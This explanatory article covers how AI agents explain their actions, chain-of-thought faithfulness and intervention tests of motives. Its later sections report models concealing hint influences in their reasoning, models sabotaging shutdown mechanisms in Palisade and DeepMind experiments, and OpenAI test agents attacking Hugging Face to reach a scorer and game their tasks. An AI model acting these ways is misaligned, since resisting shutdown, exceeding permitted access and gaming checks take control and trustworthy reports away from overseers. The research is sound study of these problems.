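| Trust, contrastive against full (medians out of 5) | 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot (p = 0.009); 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone (p = 0.042) |
| Feeling of understanding, contrastive against full | Higher in one scenario of six (p = 0.041) |
| Belief that the system acted correctly, contrastive against full | Higher in two scenarios of six (p = 0.005 and 0.040) |
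| Trust, either kind against none | No significant difference |
| Belief that the system acted correctly, full against none | Lower in two scenarios of six (p = 0.010 and 0.012) |

The difference in trust is half a point on a five-point scale for both systems. Winikoff reports medians, means and p-values for the comparisons between groups, but no standardised effect sizes.

He tested most of these questions separately for each scenario, so some of the low p-values could be due to chance. A strict correction for six tests would require a p-value below about 0.008. All four significant preferences meet this threshold, as does one of the two differences in belief between contrastive and full explanations. The difference in felt understanding and the harm from full explanations do not.

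That harm was to people's belief that the system had acted correctly. Winikoff also writes that full explanations reduced trust, but this difference wasn't significant. Median trust in the group without explanations was 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, both between the medians of the other two groups.

Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations reduce people's confidence. Full explanations also give people more reasons to disagree with. Someone who would have accepted the drone's action may object after reading how the drone ranked its options. People should lose confidence in a system when its explanation reveals a poor reason. The loss of confidence was a bad result here only because, in Winikoff's view, the systems deserved trust.

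The mixed preferences may have depended on the choice of foil. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation compared flipping the pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Participants preferred the full explanation. Winikoff suggests that they hadn't thought of tossing as a likely option, so the contrastive explanation answered a question they didn't have.

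People who trusted technology in general also tended to trust these systems, with correlations of 0.52 for the robot and 0.38 for the drone. So even a perfect explanation would probably leave some people more trusting than others.

### Feeling that you understand

Satisfaction is unreliable partly because people often think they understand things better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this with everyday objects. Participants rated their understanding of how 48 things work, including zips and can openers, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation for four of them, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the objects than before.

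People often think they understand how things work better than they do, an error called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. The owner of a kitchen robot knows how to get it to load the dishwasher, so he may think he knows how it plans. He might discover that he doesn't if he tried to write down the reasons for each step.

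*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes a 2021 study in which Michael Chromik and his colleagues found the same illusion with AI. People who received explanations of a system's individual decisions overestimated how well they understood the system, especially if they knew little about the subject. They lowered their ratings of their own understanding after taking a test. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will increase as information becomes easier to get from outside sources, including AI.

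Some explanations can influence people without giving them any information. In 1978, Ellen Langer and her colleagues called the content of such explanations *placebic* information. In their best-known experiment, someone asked to go ahead of people waiting to use a photocopier. When the request was small, 60% agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if they heard that the person was in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies". When the request was larger, the empty reason didn't help.

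Shymanski and colleagues compared placebic and useful explanations in an experiment with 189 people, who had to choose the best age for someone to start claiming a US Social Security pension. Participants did ten practice problems and saw the right answer after each one. A third of the participants saw only the answers. Another third also received placebic explanations, such as that claiming at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run. The rest received useful ones, such as that this person will live a long time and should therefore wait for higher monthly payments. Everyone then did ten test problems without help.

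On the test, the average error was 2.52 years with useful explanations, 3.05 with placebic ones and 2.87 with none. Useful explanations were significantly better than placebic ones, but they were significantly better than no explanation only when the researchers measured performance by the bonus money people earned. People who received placebic explanations were still about as satisfied with the AI agent as those who received useful ones, within half a point on a seven-point scale.

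Shymanski and colleagues conclude that satisfaction ratings can't identify useful explanations, but their measure was narrow. Two of its three statements were about enjoying the agent or working with it, and only one was about the agent's explanations. They also asked whether the explanations had helped people understand the problems, which is closer to what Hoffman and colleagues' scale measures. For those questions, the data could not show whether the two groups' ratings differed or were equivalent. The experiment is stronger evidence that people can enjoy an agent that teaches them nothing than it is that every satisfaction scale would fail to identify useful explanations.

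If a robot said, "I went to the dishwasher first because that was the best way to do my task," its explanation would be placebic, because its owner could have assumed this already.

### Asking people what the agent will do next

Shymanski and colleagues tested whether people could apply what they had learned to new problems. Researchers can do the same for an agent by describing a new situation and asking people what the agent will do. Hoffman and colleagues recommend such prediction tasks as a quick way to examine someone's mental model. They advise asking people how confident they are in each prediction and why they made it.

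Suppose three people saw the kitchen robot open the dishwasher before it fetched the cup, and each heard a different explanation. Ann heard only that this was the best way to do the task, so she expects the same order again. Ben heard that the door was shut. Cara heard that the door was shut and that the robot needs empty hands to open it. The researcher asks all three what the robot will do first in new situations.

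| New situation | Ann expects | Ben expects | Cara expects | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on the table, dishwasher open | Go to the dishwasher | Get the cup | Get the cup | Gets the cup |
| Milk on the table, fridge shut | Open the fridge | Open the fridge | Open the fridge | Opens the fridge |
| Rubbish on the table, pedal bin shut | Open the bin | Open the bin | Get the rubbish | Gets the rubbish |

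Ann gets one right, Ben two and Cara three, although all three might have said they were satisfied. Ben and Cara differ on the pedal bin because the robot can open it with its hands full.

The choice of situations matters because if nine out of ten were like the fridge, Ann would score 90% without understanding anything. Hoffman and colleagues suggest using both typical and unusual cases. A researcher would also need a group that watched the robot without any explanation, to find out how much people learn just from watching. Confidence ratings can reveal an illusion of understanding, for example if Ben is certain about the bin.

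Someone can still make the right predictions for the wrong reason. Dan might believe that the robot looks inside shut appliances to check them before it uses them. He would expect it to get the cup when the dishwasher is open, to open the fridge, and to get the rubbish because a bin isn't an appliance. He would be right every time. The researcher could discover his mistake by asking for his reasons, or by adding a dishwasher that opens on a spoken command. Dan would expect the robot to go there first, but it would get the cup. (Even if Dan gave the same reason as the robot, this wouldn't show that the reason caused the robot's action.)

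Shymanski and colleagues report that Zana Buçinca and her colleagues object to prediction tests as well as ratings, arguing that neither shows how well people and an AI system will perform together. Buçinca's group says researchers should measure that joint performance directly. In the kitchen example, researchers could check whether the owner starts leaving the dishwasher open, which would cut the robot's plan from six steps to four.

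## Whether the justification is the real cause

An explanation can be entirely true and still not give the real cause of an action. Suppose the man who drove his friend to hospital had wanted for years to run the red lights on that road. His belief that his friend was dying may have justified running them. But if he would have run them with a healthy passenger too, his friend's illness isn't why he did it.

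Davidson pointed out in 1963 that someone can have a reason for an action and perform the action, yet not perform it for that reason. He argued that the reason someone acts on is the one that causes the action. Many philosophers at the time thought that giving a reason only describes an action in a way that makes sense of it, and that it was a mistake to call the reason a cause. Davidson asked how they would distinguish the reason someone acted on from another reason he also had, since both make sense of the action.

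Davidson later noticed that it isn't enough for a reason to cause the action. He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. The climber realises that letting go would rid him of it, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused him to let go, but he didn't do it for that reason, or even on purpose. So a reason has to cause the action in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what the right way is.

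A *rationalisation* is a reason offered for an action that makes it look sensible but did not produce it. (Davidson used the word for any explanation by reasons, including correct ones.) A *faithful explanation* cites what did produce the action, and it can have exactly the same wording as a rationalisation.

### People misreport their own reasons

In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe what causes their own choices. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason. When the experimenters asked whether position could have mattered, nearly all the shoppers denied it.

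In another study, students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "Name a detergent." Some had memorised "ocean–moon", which was meant to make them think of Tide. Word pairs of this kind raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. When the students explained their answers, they rarely mentioned the word pairs and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide" or "I like the Tide box." These statements may well have been true, but they don't explain why students who had seen the word pairs gave the expected answers more often.

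Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by applying theories about what usually influences such choices. Outside observers have the same theories, so they tend to give the same explanations. If this is right, an agent who seems to be reporting a cause may only be making the same guess an outside observer would make.

Ben Newell and David Shanks offered another interpretation of the stocking study in 2014. Shoppers may have examined the pairs from left to right and preferred the latest one as long as it was no worse than the others. If so, the order of examination affected their choice, and they were right to deny that position did. This is a reasonable defence of the denials, but not of any explanation that cited better quality, because the stockings were the same.

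Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested people's explanations more directly in 2005. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for the reasons, but on three trials he used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected, and some cited features that only this face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

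A reason that mentions the earrings on the face the person didn't choose can't have caused the choice. But choice blindness doesn't show that explanations are usually false when nobody switches the photographs. The choices were also close and unimportant, unlike the driver's, so people may have had little reason to remember them.

Fiery Cushman argued in 2020 that rationalisation can be useful even though it gets the cause wrong. Instincts, habits and social norms can lead people to act well without explicit reasoning. A person can then work out which beliefs and desires would have made the action rational, adopt them, and use them in later reasoning. This is inverse planning applied to oneself. For example, a cook who soaks beans because her family always did may decide that soaking removes something harmful. If she is right, she now knows to soak the beans in a new recipe. But if her family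 soaked them only to save fuel, she now has a false belief about their safety. Rationalisation therefore helps only when the habit contains good information and the person interprets it correctly.

### Records that an agent acts on

A BDI agent can avoid some of these errors because the goal-plan tree used to explain its actions can also be the structure that selects them. When the coffee agent consults the tree, finds a staff card and chooses the kitchen, an explanation taken from the tree is faithful.

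Suppose a programmer makes the agent faster by training a separate program to imitate its choices, and keeps the tree only to answer questions. The agent still goes to the kitchen and gives the same explanation, but the explanation is now a rationalisation. The programmer could test this by deleting the kitchen from the tree. If the agent still goes there, the tree isn't causing its actions.

The distinction is harder to draw for *language agents*, which are built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text in response to text. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes agents that keep files of their beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary sentences. A program gives the relevant sentences to the language model, which writes a plan. These files look much like the contents of a BDI agent, but the step from the files to the plan happens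 inside the neural network. The design doesn't guarantee that the sentence the agent later cites is the one that caused the plan.

Many language models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. To test whether this text records how a model reached its decision, researchers have secretly given models a reason to change their answers.

### Influences that models leave out

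Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers can check whether the chain of thought includes the hint as a reason.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a test of this kind in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the test used six types of hint and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that influenced its answers, while DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought were longer than faithful ones, so a detailed account of the reasoning is no sign that the account is complete. When training with rewards led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

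Young repeated the test with 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. Depending on the model, the answers acknowledged 39.7% to 89.9% of the hints that influenced them. Acknowledgment was least common for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to a user's opinion (53.9%). A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The highest rate suggests that low faithfulness isn't inevitable, but small differences between models mean little. In related work, Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

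What a user learns also depends on whether they see the reasoning or only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced a model.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Young interprets a similar gap as evidence that models recognise a hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. This may overstate the case, because the figures count keywords, and a model can mention a hint without recognising that the hint changed its answer. Final answers are also usually shorter than the reasoning, so they leave out many other things.

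These experiments show that a chain of thought can omit a cause, but not that the reasons it does contain are usually wrong. They also involve exam questions, where a model can pick an answer without much reasoning, whereas an agent working on a long task may need to write down its plans to carry them out. Young describes an argument by Bowen Baker and colleagues that chains of thought can be informative enough for monitoring a model even when they aren't perfectly faithful. A stated reason is therefore a good place to start looking for the cause, as long as someone then tests it.

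### Changing the supposed cause

The main test is to change the goal or precondition that the explanation cites, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent acts differently. Researchers call this an *intervention*.

Suppose the delivery robot goes to its charger at noon every day and explains that its battery is low. The explanation is plausible because the battery usually is low by noon, but the robot might also have a timer that sends it to the charger at noon whatever its battery level. An experimenter can find out which is the cause by changing the battery level and the time separately.

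| Situation | If the low battery is the cause | If the timer is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Noon, battery low | Goes to the charger | Goes to the charger |
| Noon, battery full | Keeps delivering | Goes to the charger |
| 9 a.m., battery low | Goes to the charger | Keeps delivering |
| 9 a.m., battery full | Keeps delivering | Keeps delivering |

Only the two middle rows can decide the matter. In everyday use, an observer may see nothing but the first and last.

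The same test works for a precondition. If the kitchen robot says it went to the dishwasher first because the door was shut, its owner can leave the door open and see whether the robot still goes there first.

A result can mislead when the agent has a backup cause. For example, a robot might have a timer that sends it to the charger at noon and a rule that sends it there when its battery is low. It would go at noon even with a full battery, but the battery still has an influence, since a low battery would send it there earlier, at nine. The experimenter has to remove both causes to stop it from going. It is also easy to change more than one thing by accident. Charging the battery in the usual way leaves the robot at the charger, so its next trip starts from a different place.

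In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson used interventions to find out why a language model exposed a company's secrets. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment. The company's documents included a legal review, which revealed that the main client was using the company's product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs, but never did so when Aditya and Gerson replaced the worrying content with something mundane.

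Several possible motives appeared in the model's reasoning, including ethics, the law and protecting investors. Aditya and Gerson removed the material relevant to each. Removing the ethical content reduced the rate of warnings from 65% to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed the material for several motives together. Replacing Myanmar with Sweden made a difference only after they had also removed material relevant to other motives.

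Ethics was the biggest single influence that Aditya and Gerson found, although the model cited another motive more often. But the decision was not purely ethical. The warning rate was 88% when the email was addressed to the company's board, 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. If the model's main goal had been to stop the surveillance, it should have warned the reporter and the regulator often too. They infer that the recipient's financial stake in the company also mattered.

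They point out that it is hard to know exactly what an intervention changes. For example, removing details about human rights abuses may also make the company look like a safer investment. They therefore recommend testing the same motive in several ways and trusting a conclusion more when the results agree.

### Why some models avoided being shut down

A dispute that began in 2025 shows how much the choice of intervention matters. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some language models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the fuller version of the study, which covers thirteen models. Each model solved a series of maths problems and ran a command to get the next one. Partway through, the model received a message that the next use of the command would shut it down. Palisade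 counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later questions.

OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports a total of over 100,000 trials, with resistance rates of up to 97%, even when models were explicitly told to allow shutdown.

A desire to survive would explain these models' sabotage, but so would their instructions to finish the maths, because staying switched on was a precondition for finishing it.

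Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar experiment on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The resulting paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, reports how often the model complied in 1,000 runs of each version.

| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown message arrives during the task | 7% |
| The same, with advance instructions to comply | 84% |
| The same, but instructions say that shutdown takes priority and how to comply | 100% |
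| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after it is wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

DeepMind counted a run as compliant only if Gemini immediately asked for the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown. Gemini did this in 7% of runs. In many of the others, it tried to submit its answers early or save its work, which isn't sabotage. In the version with advance instructions, however, some of its responses were attempts to disable the shutdown script.

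The last version is the best test of whether the model wanted to survive. The model would still be shut down, but it had no maths left to finish. If it valued staying on for its own sake, it still had a motive to resist. The threat to wipe and replace it should have strengthened that motive, but made no difference either. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs of each.

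DeepMind concluded that the models resisted because they had conflicting instructions and didn't know which took priority. The third version doesn't fully establish this, because it both gave shutdown priority over the maths and told the model to keep asking for the next problem. DeepMind added the second instruction because Gemini sometimes thought it should comply by doing nothing. Thorstad attributes the improvement to this instruction, while DeepMind emphasises the priority. Testing the two changes separately would show how much each contributed.

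The 100% figures also don't rule out rare failures. A model that resisted in 0.3% of runs would have about a 5% chance of showing no resistance in 1,000 runs. DeepMind accepts that resistance might reappear in a larger sample or a modified version of the task.

Palisade also tried clearer instructions, with less success. Thorstad reports that telling models to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling them to allow it even if it interrupted their task left Grok 4 at 67%. Its rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others. *The Law of Stop* reports that most models became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions and ranks above the user's instructions. This result fits poorly with DeepMind's explanation, since a higher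 rank should make an instruction's priority clearer.

In its own experiment, DeepMind found that Palisade's clearer instructions worked less well than DeepMind's. It takes this as further evidence that models are very sensitive to wording and don't have a strong drive to survive. It doesn't rule out a mild preference for staying on, but thinks this experiment is too noisy to measure one. Gemini's reasoning adds to the noise. In 33% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply with the original version, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Gemini failed less often with advance instructions, but the figure for those failures was 89%.

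A commenter on DeepMind's post objected that clear instructions don't remove the reasoning that led to the resistance. In his view, the models recognise that staying on helps them achieve their goals, but currently care more about following explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied that resisting shutdown to avoid interrupting a particular task is different from having a general tendency to preserve oneself, and he thought the desire to finish the task was enough to explain the results. The commenter answered that this was exactly what worried him, because the same reasoning applies to many other tasks and to other harmful actions that nobody has thought to forbid.

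Both sides therefore accept that the models may have resisted shutdown in order to finish the maths, but they disagree about how worrying that is. The evidence favours the precondition, that a model must stay on to finish its task, over a desire to survive as the cause of the resistance, mainly because the models always complied once the task was over. Thorstad adds that the models were tested on a single kind of task, in which resisting shutdown did no significant harm, and that most of the resistance to clear instructions came from Grok 4. The results provide little evidence about what a model would do in a very different situation.

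### Judging the motives of the Hugging Face agents

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) tries to establish why. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought.

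The agents were working on a test of hacking skills, and many had impossible tasks. They looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had followed the rules. As far as METR knows, OpenAI was not using such a check, so a false belief explains much of what the agents did. METR concluded that they seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

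METR examined motives by having AI systems analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
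| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target of the task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis also assigned each agent a primary motive. Around 60% were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and roughly 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other attempts. METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want those records for a reason other than copying a solution. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting.

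METR said that several limitations made it less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones. It had no time to inspect the classifications carefully, and the dataset had small gaps. The analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often accepted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Sol also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that Sol was misleading it.

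The classifications also rely on what agents wrote in their reasoning, and the experiments with hints show that models can leave out what influenced them. METR could not test the motives by intervening on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. Otherwise, the investigators could have told some agents exactly how the scorer worked and checked whether they still wanted to join.

Events during the incident provide some weaker evidence. One agent that had organised much of the earlier work hoped Hugging Face's systems would be connected to the test. It seemed to lose interest once other agents found no sign of a connection, as you would expect if that hope had motivated it. But its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.

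Some agents also agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their chances of passing their own tasks, or end their runs, so that others could learn from the results. This counts against the idea that they wanted above all to keep running or to pass. The evidence is weaker when the agents already expected to fail.

METR has better evidence for its claim that the agents often knew the attack was outside their task. The agents wrote this explicitly, and METR found no case where an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. Knowing that an action is forbidden doesn't explain why an agent does it, but it does rule out the innocent explanation that the agent thought the action was allowed.

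### Errors, habits and effects of training

Some surprising actions have no justifying goal or precondition. Someone who sets out for the shops on a Saturday but drives to work by mistake may be able to give a reason for going to the office, such as unfinished paperwork, but he really went there out of habit.

Psychologists can test whether an action is a habit by making its supposed goal undesirable. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then gave them pellets along with a drug that made them ill. The rats pressed the lever less afterwards, which suggests that they had been pressing it to get the pellets. Adams found that rats with much longer training kept pressing anyway. An observer who saw only the training could have said that both groups pressed the lever to get pellets.

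Language models can have comparable tendencies. *Stated Values, Revealed Habits* recommends thinking of these tendencies as habits, since calling them values or preferences can be misleading. Aditya and Gerson traced one case of deception by DeepSeek-R1 to a tendency to stay consistent with its supposed earlier behaviour, which they had made up for the experiment. The other models they studied didn't behave this way. *Model Incrimination* reports that Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts because it tends to choose whatever requires less effort.

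Training might also explain some of what happened at Hugging Face. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they followed requests from unfamiliar agents so readily. METR did not investigate this. If the explanation is right, an agent that joined the attack because another agent asked may have had no further goal in doing so.

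The action may also be a simple error. An agent that puts a bug in the program that monitors it may be trying to escape supervision, or it may have written bad code. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes critics' point that even worrying actions often have harmless explanations. Researchers also find many of these actions by searching for them, so they can't tell how common the actions are in ordinary use.

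Poorly designed tests make it harder to choose between explanations. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* points out that conflicting instructions can produce behaviour that looks interesting but only reveals a flaw in the test. DeepMind makes this criticism of the shutdown experiment.

### Comparing explanations with and without goals

Many goals fit any one action, so finding one that fits isn't enough to show that the agent has it. An observer should also compare that explanation with ones that cite no goal, and ask which best predicts what the agent will do when circumstances change.

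In the charger example, suppose the observer initially thinks the battery and the timer are equally likely to be the cause. He charges the battery fully, and the robot still goes to the charger at noon. If this would happen 5% of the time when the battery is the cause and 90% of the time when the timer is, the timer is now 18 times as likely as the battery. The robot's own explanation, "my battery was low", is now much less likely than one that doesn't mention a goal.

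The comparison has to allow for an agent that pursues its goal badly. Suppose a weak chess program loses nine games out of ten against a strong opponent. "It wants to lose" predicts these results better than "it wants to win and plays perfectly". But "it wants to win and looks only two moves ahead" also predicts the losses, and it predicts that the program will capture an undefended queen. The observer could test this by giving the program a weaker opponent, since a program that wanted to lose would still lose.

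Explanations that don't cite a goal also need testing, because "it was a habit" and "that's how its developers trained it" can fit almost any action after the fact. To be useful, such explanations should predict that the agent will repeat the action even when the action no longer serves the supposed goal, as the overtrained rats did.

### Whether language models have goals at all

Some people would reject any explanation of a language model's behaviour in terms of its goals. *Unsettled Law* (2024) argues that generative AI models have no desires or intentions, because they only use statistical associations to produce text that is likely to be coherent. But it concedes that a model which receives a task, compares ways of doing it and carries one out starts to look like it has something like intent.

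Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents can have beliefs and desires according to most leading philosophical theories. Under one of these theories, desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. They reach the same conclusion from Davidson's view of interpretation and Dennett's intentional stance.

The main example comes from a simulated town where each resident is a language agent. One resident's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. This agent went round the town inviting everyone, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. It would be hard to explain what these conversations had in common without mentioning the party.

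This is a good reply to the argument from statistical associations. How a system works inside doesn't by itself settle whether it has goals, just as a description of someone's brain cells doesn't show that she has none. However, Eric Schwitzgebel thinks a clear case of belief also requires a disposition to have conscious experiences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that on his view, an agent without such experiences could still be a borderline case.

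In practice, a language model's motives may not be stable enough to explain what it does. A commenter on *Why Did My Model Do That?* points to an experiment in which Kimi K2 Thinking read a file containing a secret number. When the researchers continued the conversation and asked the model about its own action, 80% of the time it said that reading the file was legitimate. When they showed it the same record from outside and asked about it in the third person, it never said so. The researchers call this rationalisation. The commenter thinks it is also evidence against a fixed motive, because the model reasons differently in each context.

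A model that had a definite motive when it read the file could still give both answers, since people also judge their own actions more kindly than other people's. But the two answers make it risky to treat a goal as a permanent feature of the model. It is safer to attribute the goal to a particular agent, with its instructions and memory, for as long as those last.

Researchers could test whether the party goal caused the agent to send invitations by deleting the goal from its description and running the simulation again. If the agent sent no invitations without the goal, but still sent them when researchers kept the goal and changed the rest of the description, that would be good evidence that the goal was the cause. Researchers would not need to decide whether the agent wanted a party in the way a person would.
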